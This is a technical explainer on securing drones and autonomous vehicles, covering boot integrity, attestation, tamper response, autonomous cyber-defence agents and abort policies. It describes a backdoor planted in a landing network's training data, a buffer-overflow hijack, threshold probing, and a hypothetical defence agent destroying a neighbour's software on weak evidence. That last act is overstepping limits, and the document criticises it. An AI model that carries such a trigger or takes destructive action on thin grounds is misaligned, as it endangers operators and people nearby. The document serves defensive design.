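A built-in self-test checks for broken parts. The drone's processor writes patterns to its memory and reads them back, sends a signal from the radio transmitter directly into the receiver, and compares a checksum of the stored program with a recorded value. During the flight, it repeats a shorter version for the most critical functions. The interval between these tests must be shorter than the time a fault takes to cause harm. If a failed height sensor could bring the drone down in two seconds, testing that sensor once a minute is too infrequent.

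Passing the test is good evidence that nothing is broken. If one drone in 100 has a fault at power-on and the test finds 95% of faults, only about one in 2,000 drones that pass is still faulty. But passing is very weak evidence against tampering, because anyone who can change the program can also change the recorded checksum or replace the test with one that always passes.

### Secure boot

Secure boot makes such a replacement much harder, because each program checks the next one before starting it. Nothing checks the first program, so it has to be unchangeable. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls it the core root of trust for measurement. On the drone, the process would work like this:

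1. The processor runs code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip, together with a public key.
2. This code calculates a hash of the next program, the boot loader. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the file changes. The code then uses the public key to check the manufacturer's signature on the hash.
3. If the signature is valid, the boot loader starts and checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system then checks the flight software.
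4. If a signature is invalid, start-up stops or a backup copy starts instead.

An attacker can alter any of these files but can't sign the altered version without the manufacturer's private key. A successful secure boot therefore proves that the manufacturer signed every program in the chain. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the chip needs a counter that records the lowest version it may accept.

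Secure boot doesn't check files outside the chain of software it verifies. Drones typically store their waypoints in on-board memory or on a removable micro SD card (Rout and Kumar, 2025, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*). Someone who swaps the card can send a drone to the wrong place even if its software is intact, unless that software also checks a signature on the route.

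Halting startup because of an invalid signature is also riskier when nobody is on site. A ground station that halts stays off until the next visit, and a drone whose computer restarts in the air has only seconds to recover. As a fallback, designers can store a second signed copy of the software, or a small signed program that can only keep the drone level and land it.

### Measured boot and attestation

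Measured boot doesn't block anything. Each program records the hash of the next one before starting it, usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor. Software can't overwrite the TPM's register but can only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. If an attacker has replaced the operating system, the genuine boot loader records the altered system's hash before that system runs. The altered system can add more entries, but it can't find any that return the register to the expected value, because that would require inverting the hash function. A restart clears the register, but the boot loader then records the altered system's hash again.

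Remote attestation sends this record to a verifier. *DB-PAISA* (2024) describes the usual exchange: the verifier sends a new challenge, the device returns an authenticated report that covers both its software and the challenge, and the verifier checks the report. Including the challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The device needs trustworthy components to measure its software, store the results and keys, and sign the report. Engineers call these the roots of trust for measurement, storage and reporting.

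A valid report proves which software the device loaded, but not that the software is free of bugs or still behaves as its programmers intended.

### Subverting a correct program while it runs

Suppose a drone's flight software reserves 64 bytes of memory for a radio message, and an attacker sends 80. The extra 16 bytes can overwrite the return address, where the processor should continue after handling the message. The processor then jumps to an address the attacker chose. By chaining together fragments of the drone's own program, the attacker could switch off the motors without changing any files, so a new hash of the program would still match the original.

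*On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes such overflows as common in embedded systems, because engineers often write the software in C or C++, which don't prevent them. Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a defence that works on the device itself. Engineers list in advance the jumps the program can legitimately make, and small checks compare the actual jumps with that list. For return addresses, the software can keep a second copy in protected memory, called a shadow stack, and stop the program if the copies differ.

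Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed several dozen of these defences. They found that it is hard to list exactly which jumps are legitimate in a complex program, so many practical versions allow more jumps than necessary, and researchers have used the extra jumps to get past the checks. CFI also misses most attacks that change only data. For example, if the overflow changes the drone's battery reserve from 40 minutes to 4, every jump the program makes is still legitimate.

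Control-flow attestation can expose some of these attacks because it sends a verifier a signed record of the path that the program took. The record might show that the drone never ran its return-home routine even though its battery was low. But someone has to receive and interpret the record, and Ammar and colleagues found that researchers had mostly overlooked how to interpret it.

Software checks make the program slower and larger, while hardware checks need a suitable chip. The first control-flow attestation system, *C-FLAT* (2016), condensed the whole path into one fingerprint to save memory. However, the verifier then has to work out which path produced the fingerprint, and 20 two-way branches give more than a million possible paths. Later systems keep the full record, but if the drone logged 100,000 jumps a second at 4 bytes each, the record would reach 2.2 gigabytes in ninety minutes.

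In *LO-FAT*, Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues (2017) added a hardware monitor to a prototype processor that recorded a program's execution path without stalling the program. But *RunPBA* (2025) points out that custom hardware is expensive and complicated to adopt, and uses security features already present in off-the-shelf processors to reduce the overhead. That is probably more realistic for a small drone, which can't carry much extra weight or spare much power.

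The designer also has to decide what happens after a violation. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents PAIR, a design that blocks the offending task until it receives an update but lets other tasks continue. This would work well if an attacker had subverted the drone's mapping software, but blocking a subverted flight controller would make the drone fall unless a second controller could take over.

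### Why a compromised device can't verify itself

A check is useful only if something acts on the result, and an attacker who controls the computer can prevent that. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they tested traffic-light control in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*. An emergency vehicle requested a green light from a roadside computer, which had to pass an integrity check before it could grant the request. The vehicle's approach to the traffic light was simulated, but the roadside computer, its TPM and the vehicle's communication unit were real.

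When the researchers altered a protected file on the roadside computer, the next check detected the change and the light stayed red. However, the programs that evaluated the evidence and acted on it ran on the same computer. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker in full control of that computer could suppress the result. They suggest moving the verifier to another machine, or having the traffic-light controller obtain its own result before changing the light.

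A hardware root of trust solves only part of the problem. It gives a drone a signing key that the main software can't read and a record that this software can't rewrite, so altered software can't produce a valid report that it is intact. But the root of trust can't make a compromised computer act on the result. It also has to be small, because a flaw in it can compromise the whole system.

### How quickly the evidence becomes outdated

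Even an honest result describes the past. The roadside computer renewed its integrity evidence every 2 seconds, so an attack could have happened since the last check. Nikou and colleagues required the evidence, at the time of the decision, to be no older than the vehicle's travel time to the junction when it made the request. The shortest distance at which the vehicle can ask is then:

d = v × (L + A)

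Here v is the vehicle's speed, L is the time needed for the decision, and A is the age of the evidence when the request arrives. In 50 measurements, 95% of decisions took no more than 0.56 seconds, which gives these distances:

| Age of the evidence | At 50 km/h | At 80 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
| 2 seconds | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 10 seconds, the longest interval the verifier tolerated | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

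The researchers calculated these distances from measured decision times and did not measure the age of the evidence for each request. The distances still show that checking more often can matter more than checking faster. The integrity query took 33 milliseconds on average, out of 423 for the whole decision.

Flooding the network with messages raised the average decision time to 539 milliseconds in seven trials, so an attacker who can't forge anything might still delay a decision until it is useless. Nikou and colleagues' system distinguishes between refusals caused by tampering, by outdated evidence and by late decisions. A drone's software should do the same, because the software can replace outdated evidence with a new measurement, while tampering may be a reason to abandon the flight.

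### Who can verify when the link is down

The most direct solution is a second computer on board. *Cyber Security aboard Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2023) presents a chip design for drones about 10 cm across that includes a separate security processor called OpenTitan. In the demonstration, OpenTitan detected a security breach in the rest of the chip and blinked a light through output pins that the main processor can't control. The light doesn't help when nobody can see the drone, but the same kind of connection could switch the motors to a backup controller. Software that defends a vehicle against intruders also needs to run outside the computer it protects.

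Vehicles travelling in a group can check one another. *PADS* (2018), a protocol for moving groups of devices, reports each device as healthy, compromised or unknown. The "unknown" category is important because a drone behind a hill may be healthy but out of reach. Relying on peers also creates a risk, since an attacker who captures one device may endanger the whole group. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) considers it a minimum requirement that compromising one device doesn't affect the security of the others. Giving each device its own key is one way to meet this requirement.

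A drone that travels alone can carry proof of an earlier check. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) describes a "passport" model, in which a device stores a verifier's result and presents it when needed. The survey drone could obtain a passport before take-off and present it at a remote charging station an hour later. The passport would show only that the drone was intact before take-off, so the station would need a rule for whether to accept a result that old.

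Unattended devices can also measure themselves and store the results. *ERASMUS* (2017) does this on a fixed schedule and protects each result with a key shared with the verifier, who can collect the results at any time. The results give the verifier evidence of an attack but don't stop it. If a ground station measures itself every ten minutes, hostile software that arrives at a random time and stays for four minutes has a 40% chance of being detected. That chance is close to zero if the attacker knows the schedule, so the measurement times should be unpredictable.

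A sealed key lets the device restrict data to approved software without a verifier. Before deployment, the operator stores a key in the TPM and specifies the register value that approved software produces. After each start-up, the TPM releases the key only if the register has that value. The operator might encrypt the survey images or the credentials for the charging station with this key, so that altered software can't decrypt them.

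The key stays in ordinary memory after its release, so an attacker who subverts the program later can steal it. The key shouldn't protect anything the drone needs to stay in the air, because a restart with a damaged file could then leave the flight controller without its settings.

### Opened cases and captured devices

An attacker who can open the case may be able to read the keys straight from the circuit board. To detect this, designers can fit a switch under the lid, a light sensor inside, or a fine wire mesh around the electronics that breaks when someone drills through it. When a sensor triggers, the device erases its keys. If the device stores encrypted survey images, erasing the only key makes them unreadable. This is much faster than overwriting the images, because a key may be only 32 bytes long, while a full memory card could take minutes to overwrite.

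Attackers may disconnect the main battery first, so the tamper sensors need a backup battery. Some devices keep their keys in memory that loses its contents without power. That protects the keys if someone cuts the supply, but a flat backup battery also erases them.

Accidental erasure is a serious problem for equipment in remote places. A hard landing can bend the case, a cracked seal can let in light, and a technician can forget to turn off the sensors before a repair. Suppose an operator has 100 ground stations, each with a 1% chance of a false trigger every month. On average, one station a month will lose its keys. If technicians visit every eight weeks, each affected station will be out of service for about four weeks on average.

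The operator could require two sensors to trigger before the device erases anything. If their false triggers were independent, the expected rate of false erasures would fall to about one station every eight years. In practice the rate would fall less, because one hard knock can trigger both sensors. The device would also miss more intrusions. If each sensor independently detects 90% of intrusions, both will trigger in only 81% of them.

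A graduated response loses less than erasing the keys at the first alarm. The first sensor to trigger could make the station stop using its keys and report the event, and the second could make it erase them. The station could also keep a separate key used only to request new ones, which the operator would grant after an inspection. A flying drone should not erase any key it needs to get home, since turbulence or a bird strike could trigger a sensor.

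Software updates can also lock a device out of its own keys by accident. An update changes the program's hash, so the TPM no longer releases a key sealed to the old version. The operator has to seal the key to the new version before installing the update, and keep a spare copy of the key somewhere safe.

### Signals whose absence reveals capture

Some physical attacks don't trigger a device's tamper sensors, but they usually require the attacker to take the device offline for a while. *slimIoT* (2018) assumes that extracting secrets from a device takes at least a few minutes. A device that sends a regular signal, or heartbeat, at short enough intervals would therefore miss at least one during the attack.

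In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), neighbouring devices pass on a new secret in each heartbeat period. To receive the next secret, a device must prove that it holds the current one, so a device that misses a period can't rejoin with the secret it has. The protection fails if an attack takes less than two periods. If the fastest attack takes ten minutes, the period can be at most five minutes.

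Short periods cause false alarms when radio messages get lost. A station that sends a heartbeat every five minutes sends 288 a day. If 1% of them get lost, it will seem to disappear about three times a day. Allowing three attempts in each period reduces this to about once in nine and a half years, if losses are independent. But a storm that blocks the radio for an hour would stop all three attempts, and the protocol would lock out an undamaged station as if it had been captured.

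The operator also has to limit what an attacker gains from a captured device. *slimIoT* considers an attacker who records the group's messages while extracting keys from one device and could then decrypt later messages. Its protocol therefore replaces the shared keys in all healthy devices when it detects a capture.

A survey drone out of radio contact can't send heartbeats, but its operator knows when it should return. If the drone is due back after ninety minutes and arrives after three hours, the operator should treat it as possibly captured and keep its keys blocked until someone has inspected it.

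### Stored neural networks

The drone stores a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, in a file that it can check in the same way as a program. The manufacturer signs a hash of the file. Before loading the network, the drone computes a new hash and compares it with the signed one, which detects a change to even one weight. The signature should also cover the settings for preparing the camera image and the alarm thresholds, because changing a threshold can disable a monitor without altering the network.

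Weights can also change after the network is loaded into memory. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The software can detect such changes by recalculating the hash during the flight. Hashing a 50-megabyte network at 100 megabytes per second takes half a second of processing time, which the drone might need for other work.

A hash can't detect a flaw that was in the network before the manufacturer signed it. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred pictures of rocky ground with an orange sheet on it, all labelled "clear", to the training data for the drone's landing network. The trained network might pass every test that doesn't include an orange sheet. The manufacturer then signs it, and the hash matches on every drone. The attacker can then make a drone land on rocks by putting an orange sheet there.

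Monitoring the network's internal features may not help, because the sheet was in the training data and the features it produces may count as familiar. Engineers can keep a signed record of where each picture came from, test the network with unusual objects, or compare it with a second network trained on data from another source. These measures make a planted flaw harder to hide but can't prove that there isn't one.

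### Attacking a simulated group of vehicles

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested what happens when several of these protections fail. They built a digital twin that simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast, using real autopilot software. Software combined radar, radio and camera evidence of an intruding drone, and could send a vehicle to intercept it only after a supervisor, played by a script, approved.

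Each vehicle also had a safety board that received data only from the vehicle's own sensors. In the attack tests, the drones' boards blocked commands if an obstacle was less than 10 metres away, the drone tilted too far, the battery was low or the sensor data were too old.

The researchers first ran 60 simulations without attacks, in which the evidence was contradictory, the camera's confirmation came too late, or the supervisor refused. The software did not launch a mission in any of them. The researchers then simulated attacks, running each configuration at least ten times.

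| Attack | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged mission sends a drone towards a building | Movement program obeys the board | No collisions; closest approach 6.2 m on average |
| Forged mission sends a drone towards a building | Separate gate enforces the board's decision | No collisions; closest approach 6.3 m on average |
| Compromised movement program steers at a building | Program is supposed to obey the board | Collision in every run, at about 5 m/s |
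| Compromised movement program steers at a building | Separate gate enforces the board's decision | No collisions; drone stopped 5.9 m away on average |
| False sensor data describe a target that doesn't exist | Supervisor approves | Mission launched in every run |
| False sensor data describe a target that doesn't exist | Supervisor refuses | No missions |
| Safety board's clock held at zero | All sensors healthy | Every command blocked |

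The software accepted the forged mission because it did not check who had sent its messages. The drone set off towards the building, and only the safety board stopped it. When the attack compromised the movement program, the board detected the danger just as well, but the program ignored it. Nikou and colleagues found the same weakness in their roadside computer. The autopilot received an average of 18 unsafe commands per run, and the drone collided every time. Adding a separate gate between the program and the autopilot reduced both the unsafe commands and the collisions to zero.

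The software treated the false sensor data as real every time, and only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission. A machine out of contact with its supervisor would have to detect the false data itself or follow rules that limit what it may do without approval.

Borghoff and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 28% for the true collision rate when there were no collisions in ten runs. The runs also varied little, so they don't show how the safety board would handle other kinds of attack. An earlier version of the coordination software had a bug that sent both drones to the same target. They collided even though their safety boards were active, because each had only one distance sensor, which pointed straight ahead. The boards were programs running on the same workstation as everything else, so the experiment tested their logic but could not test whether a physical board would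 survive an attack that took over the whole computer.

The most worrying result was that freezing the clock could stop a safety board from detecting outdated readings. The board calculates a reading's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. In the attack that held the clock at zero, the board couldn't establish that any reading was recent, so it blocked every command and a healthy vehicle stayed on the ground. The researchers then tested the board on its own with a limit of 5 seconds and made its sensors stop sending data. The board flagged the readings as outdated after 5.02 seconds on average when the clock was running, but did not flag them in any of the ten runs with the clock frozen at a plausible value.

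A frozen clock is dangerous because the last sensor reading never appears out of date. If a drone's distance sensor stops when a wall is 40 metres away, the board will keep using 40 metres while the drone flies into the wall. Checks on the values themselves still worked with a frozen clock, but they require a sensor that is still sending data. When a sensor reported an obstacle 5 metres away, the board blocked the command within about 0.1 seconds on average.

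Borghoff and colleagues recommend an independent timer on the safety board that other software can't alter. The survey drone would also need one for its integrity evidence, since a frozen clock would make an old attestation result look new. Even with a good timer, a drone flying at 10 metres per second can travel 50 metres on outdated readings under a 5-second limit, so designers have to set the limit according to the vehicle's speed and stopping distance.

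## Judging whether a threat exceeds the system's competence

An alarm from a sensor check or an integrity check shows that something is outside its normal range. It doesn't show what the cause is or whether the system can cope with it. To judge that, the software has to take four steps:

1. Decide whether anything is wrong.
2. Estimate whether the cause is a fault, an attack or unfamiliar conditions.
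3. List the responses that are still available.
4. Estimate whether any of them would work in time.

A threat exceeds the system's competence when none of the available responses is likely enough to work.

### From an alarm to its likely cause

Suppose the survey drone raises an alarm when its satellite position differs too much from the predicted one. Attacks affect 1 flight in 1,000 and faults affect 1 in 100. The alarm follows 95% of attacks, 90% of faults and 1% of normal flights. Leaving out unfamiliar conditions for now, 100,000 flights would produce these alarms:

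| Cause | Flights | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| Fault | 1,000 | 900 | 45% |
| Nothing wrong | 98,900 | 989 | 50% |

The last column is the probability of each cause after an alarm, calculated with Bayes' rule. The alarm catches almost every attack, but only about one alarm in twenty comes from an attack, because attacks are rare.

In a region where attacks affect 1 flight in 5, the same alarm has a 92% chance of being caused by an attack, about a 4% chance of being caused by a fault, and about a 4% chance of being a false alarm. An attack is more likely than a fault when attacks affect more than about 1 flight in 106.

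The attack rate is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Solder joints crack at a fairly steady rate, but people decide when and where to attack, and satellite interference in the Middle East grew within days in 2026. A drone out of contact has only the rate its operator set before take-off. Its software can repeat the calculation with several rates and check whether the best response changes. If the response stays the same, an error within that range of rates does no harm.

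### What a second check adds

A second check helps most if it responds differently to different causes. For example, the drone could also measure received power, which usually rises during spoofing. Suppose this power check raises an alarm in 80% of attacks and on 2% of other flights, and its errors are independent of the position alarm's errors.

| Cause | After the position alarm | If the power check also raises an alarm | If the power check stays silent |
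|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Fault | 45% | 16% | 47% |
| Nothing wrong | 50% | 17% | 52% |

Suppose the designers instead add a second program that compares the same position readings with the same predictions. It raises an alarm whenever the first program does, so the probabilities stay at 5%, 45% and 50%. If the software wrongly treats the two alarms as independent, it will calculate an 89% chance of a fault and only a 1% chance that nothing is wrong, when the true chance that nothing is wrong is still 50%.

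Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes, because they share an antenna, a battery or a programmer's assumption. Engineers can measure the overlap by counting how often the second check gives a false alarm on flights where the first also gave one. This requires many flights, because if the first check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 normal flights produce only about ten to count.

### Whether any response would work in time

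The drone doesn't need to know the cause if one response works against all of them. Suppose simulations give these chances of keeping the drone on a safe course over farmland:

| Response | During an attack | During a fault | With nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 5% | 20% | 99% |
| Restart the satellite receiver | 5% | 70% | 99% |
| Ignore the receiver and navigate by camera | 90% | 90% | 95% |

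The software multiplies each chance by the probability of that cause and adds the results:

P(response works) = Σ P(cause | alarms) × P(response works in time | cause)

If only the position alarm has gone off, navigating by camera has a 92% chance of working, restarting the receiver 81%, and carrying on 59%. When the power check has also raised an alarm, the camera's chance is still 91%, but restarting falls to 32% and carrying on to 24%. If the operator requires at least a 90% chance, the drone can meet that requirement in both cases by switching to the camera, even before its software has identified the cause.

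Over snow, the camera has little to track, so its chance of working might be 30% whatever the cause. The best response after both alarms is then to restart the receiver, which has a 32% chance of working. A transmitter that the drone can handle over farmland therefore exceeds its competence over snow.

A response that would otherwise work can take too long. If a false position has set the drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a hillside 300 metres away, it will crash in 30 seconds, before a 40-second restart can finish.

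CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about cyberattacks in a report with the Alan Turing Institute. In February 2022, Russian hackers released a program that disabled computers in Ukraine. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published signatures for detecting it, but the program was still disabling computers at least a month into the war. CSET concludes that the speed of detection matters less than whether defenders can act before the attackers reach their goal.

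### NATO's architecture for a vehicle without contact

The NATO research group's reference architecture describes software that would take these steps on a military vehicle after an attacker has entered one of its computers. The group calls this defending software an agent. Kott and colleagues give it five main functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Collects data about the vehicle's computers and the agent itself, and compares them with normal and abnormal patterns |
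| Planning and action selection | Generates possible responses, predicts their effects and picks one |
| Action execution | Carries out the response, monitors its effects and adjusts it |
| Collaboration and negotiation | Exchanges information with a controller or other agents |
| Learning | Uses past results to improve the other functions |

The planner alternates between listing the actions possible in the current state and predicting the states each action could lead to. In one example, the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and an unknown radio transmission has appeared. The agent could do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the entire computer system.

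Each predicted state leads to further choices, so the number of possible plans grows quickly. With ten actions at each step and three possible outcomes per action, four steps give 810,000 paths. Kott and colleagues expect the planner to skip many of them, and in an emergency the agent would choose one of the first plans it received. If a short search finds no good plan, one may still exist, but the vehicle can't use a plan that arrives too late.

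One of the paper's sketches of the learning function comes close to a test of competence. The agent keeps a record of past episodes, each with its actions and a score for the outcome. Suppose it needs a score of at least 0.75. It finds an episode that began with the two actions it has just taken and ended with a score of 0.83, so it copies the remaining actions. If no matching episode reached 0.75, the agent would have no experience of handling the problem well enough. The paper calls the sketch highly simplified and doesn't explain what the agent should do when the match is imperfect, as it usually would be for a new kind of attack.

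The architecture also includes a self-assurance component, whose name suggests that it would judge the agent's own fitness. Kott and colleagues do not describe the component, and they count "definition and a theory of agents' self-assurance" among the unsolved research problems. They also leave open when an agent should enter a fail-safe mode, what it should do in that mode, and how to measure whether the agent is good enough for service.

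The agent looks for malicious software, while other systems are supposed to detect abnormal physical behaviour. In the drone example, faults cause nearly half of the alarms. The agent can't distinguish those faults from attacks without the results of the physical checks, so designers need to connect it to the systems that run them.

### Who to ask, and what to do when nobody answers

Kott and colleagues describe how an agent would consult its controller, for example about deleting a suspicious program. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order, answers "will do" or explains why it can't, and later reports the result. If no reply arrives, the agent decides for itself. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, add a fail-safe mode to the ways in which an agent can avoid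 harming the system it protects. Together with a scenario that the group published separately, this gives an order of recourse:

1. Ask the controller.
2. Ask other agents nearby.
3. Act alone.
4. Enter a fail-safe mode.

The group doesn't set out all four steps in one procedure or give a rule for when an agent should switch from acting alone to the fail-safe mode. A designer could use the calculation above to make the agent switch when no response reaches the required chance of working.

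A missing reply can be evidence of an attack. Suppose an attack cuts the radio link 80% of the time, and the link fails 5% of the time when there is no attack. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by 16. But a survey drone beyond radio range will get no reply whether or not there is an attack, so its silence isn't evidence of one.

The agent may also not know that an attacker controls the link. In one of Kott and colleagues' examples, malicious software enters a vehicle's management system during maintenance, spreads to the battle management system and then takes over the communication system. The agent notices several suspicious connections and file changes, but it has no information when the software first enters or when it succeeds in taking over the communication system. The agent could then send its request for help through equipment the attacker controls.

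Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, accepts that malicious software may overcome the agent's "inevitably limited" capabilities, making outside intervention necessary. He recommends a clear protocol for handing control to a remote centre and back. But he also assumes that the attacker has generally disabled or faked the vehicle's communications, so the agent is most likely to need outside help when that help is unavailable. Kott does not provide a test the agent could use to recognise that it has reached its limits.

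When contact is possible, the agent has to learn when a call for help is worthwhile. Kott and colleagues include a design for a small demonstration agent whose reward has three terms, one of which is the number of justified calls divided by the number of false ones. If there are 40 attacks, an agent that makes 30 justified calls and 10 false ones scores 3 on this term. An agent that calls only in the clearest cases, with 5 justified calls and 1 false one, scores 5, although it failed to report 35 attacks. Designers would need to add a penalty for missed attacks. Long periods without contact could also teach an agent that asking is useless, so that it stays silent even after the link returns.

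### Twenty-eight seconds with an uncertain agent

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a hypothetical attack, step by step, on a battlefield device such as a phone. The times in the example are there only to show the order of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Malicious software enters the device unnoticed |
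| 0.2 seconds | It becomes active, and the agent detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 seconds | The agent asks its controller for instructions |
| 3 seconds | With no reply from the controller, the agent asks two neighbouring agents |
| 5 seconds | Both neighbours receive the request |
| 10 seconds | The agent stops waiting for replies |
| 12 seconds | It isolates the suspicious software and its communications |
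| 23 seconds | A reply arrives from one neighbour with an invalid signature |
| 28 seconds | The agent quarantines or destroys that neighbour's software |

At 12 seconds, the agent acts although it is "not confident in its assessment". It picks a fairly mild response that also lets it observe the suspicious software. But De Lucia and colleagues write that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident in both its detection and its response, because a false alarm could block essential communication. They suggest that an agent with low or moderate confidence could defer to a human analyst. The agent in their scenario has low confidence and no analyst to ask, so their rules don't cover its situation.

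One way to resolve this is to require less confidence for actions that are easy to undo. CSET similarly recommends matching the trust an agent must earn to the risk of the decisions it may make. Under such a rule, the agent could isolate the software at once and ask for advice while the isolation holds. In the scenario, it instead spends almost 10 of the 12 seconds waiting for replies while the malicious software is free to act.

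The agent's final action is harder to defend, because an invalid signature is a good reason to reject a message but weak evidence that the neighbour is compromised. An attacker who controls the neighbour's computer can often use its key to produce a valid signature. An invalid one could equally come from an outsider who doesn't have the key, or from a software error. Yet the agent destroys software on the neighbour's computer within five seconds of concluding that the neighbour may be compromised, which could remove a healthy defender during an attack. It should first have sent a new challenge and checked whether the neighbour could sign the answer.

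### An adversary that adapts to the checks

These calculations assume the detection rates are correct. Engineers measure those rates with attacks they can think of, and a more capable adversary's activity may look like normal operation. De Lucia and colleagues note that their lightweight detection software can't find malicious software inside encrypted messages, and that attackers may avoid detection by splitting an attack into fragments.

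Suppose the drone flies where attacks affect 1 flight in 5, and no alarm has sounded. If the alarm detects 95% of attacks, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1%. If the attacker's method sets off the alarm on only 1% of flights, the same rate as on normal flights, the chance is still 20%, but software that assumes the 95% detection rate will calculate 1%.

An attacker can also learn the alarm threshold. Suppose the attacker knows that the drone visibly changes course when its position jumps by more than some distance between 0 and 16 metres. The attacker could try 8 metres first, then halve the remaining range each time, and find the threshold to within half a metre in five attempts. With noise, the attacker would need more attempts, but could buy the same model and practise on it without alerting anyone. Designers can make the result less useful by varying the threshold at random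 between flights, though the drone will raise more false alarms when the threshold is low and miss more attacks when it is high.

Agents that learn their responses may also have to work in networks that don't exactly match their training environment. CSET lists the ability to do so among the requirements for reliable autonomous defence. It found that the agents and simulated networks of the time allowed for fewer variables and possibilities than those researchers use for games such as Go. No autonomous cyber-defence system was in operational use when CSET carried out its study. Theron and colleagues had written in 2018 that the NATO architecture's feasibility and its ability to fight malicious software had yet to be evaluated.

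### Threats that the model can't express

A threat model lists what an attacker might do and which parts of the system could be affected. The NATO architecture draws part of its list from public catalogues of known attack patterns and vulnerabilities. A cause that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so the software will attribute the symptoms to causes that are on the list.

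The drone example has this flaw because it leaves out unfamiliar conditions. Suppose such conditions affect 1 flight in 50, and 40% of those flights set off the alarm. Out of 100,000 flights, unfamiliar conditions then cause 800 alarms that the original calculation didn't include. After an alarm, the true probabilities are 3% for an attack, 33% for a fault, 29% for unfamiliar conditions and 35% for nothing wrong. Software without the extra category will still calculate 5% for an attack, 45% for a fault and 50% for nothing wrong.

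Adding a category called "other" helps only a little, because nobody knows how often an unknown cause would set off the alarm. A better test is to check how well the readings fit the best explanation on the list. If a combination of readings would occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights under every listed cause, the software should treat its whole diagnosis as unreliable. This test misses an unknown attack whose symptoms resemble those of an ordinary fault.

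### Measuring what the system can still do

A system can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring its remaining margins and options instead of identifying the threat. Suppose the drone has 70% of its battery left and is using 1.4% per minute, which is enough for 50 minutes. The flight home takes 30 minutes and the operator requires 10 in reserve, so the drone has 10 minutes left for work. If the remaining strips need 25 minutes, it cannot finish the survey. The result is the same whether the extra consumption comes from ice, a worn motor or altered control software.

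Two experiments described earlier support this approach. Borghoff and colleagues' safety board, with a separate gate enforcing its decisions, prevented collisions in two different attacks without identifying either. Cao and colleagues' progress checkers showed that a robot arm was failing when the checks on specific assumptions had not found the cause.

The measurements have to come from sources that the threat doesn't control. A spoofed position would distort the energy margin, and a frozen clock could hide outdated readings. Some threats don't reduce any margin until the harm occurs. If an attacker has trained the drone's landing network to accept rocks marked with an orange sheet, the battery, height and position will all look normal until the drone touches down.

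Designers can prepare for this by removing components one at a time from the list of those the drone can rely on and counting the safe responses that remain. If the drone loses its satellite receiver, it can still fly home by camera over farmland but may have no reliable way home over snow. The software can detect that the drone has no backup for the receiver over snow before any alarm sounds, without knowing who might attack or how.

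## Choosing between continuing and aborting

After its position alarm, the survey drone has a 50% chance of being impaired, because attacks and faults together cause about half of such alarms. It has an hour of work left and a half-hour flight home. Whether it should continue or turn back depends on this probability and on how much the survey and the drone are worth.

### Success against survival

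Researchers judge an abort policy by two probabilities. The mission success probability is the chance that the system completes its task. The system survival probability is the chance that the system is not lost, whether or not it completes the task. For example, a drone that turns back and lands safely has survived but has not completed its task.

An extra reason to abort can lower the probability that a mission succeeds but can't raise it, because an aborted mission counts as a failure. It usually raises the probability that the system survives, because the system spends less time exposed to danger. Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025), in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*, prove the claim about success for systems that abort after a set number of component failures. A mission completed before the second failure is also completed before the third,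 so a system that aborts at the third failure succeeds at least as often as one that aborts at the second.

Operators can set a minimum probability of survival and maximise the chance of mission success, or they can assign a value to both survival and success and minimise the expected loss. *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023) reviews 59 papers and finds both approaches, but no evidence that anyone uses these policies in practice. The published results are calculated from models rather than recorded from real flights.

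### Aborting after a number of shocks

The standard policy bases the decision to abort on the number of shocks, which are sudden damaging events such as bursts of electromagnetic interference. *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2017) analyses a system that aborts at the m-th shock and then starts a rescue, such as a flight home. Lowering m makes the system more likely to survive but less likely to complete its mission. Later versions add a cut-off time, after which the system continues its task regardless of how many shocks it receives.

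*Optimizing time-varying performance and mission aborting policy in resource constrained missions* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) applies this policy to a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that flies to a target and sends photographs back to base.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance to the target | 10 km |
| Speed, v | 36 to 72 km/h |
| Power draw | 9000/v + 0.004v³ watts |
| Battery | 200 watt-hours |
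| Shocks on the way out | 5.7 an hour on average |
| Shocks on the way to a landing site, at lower altitude | 4.2 an hour on average |
| Chance of surviving the first shock | 90% |
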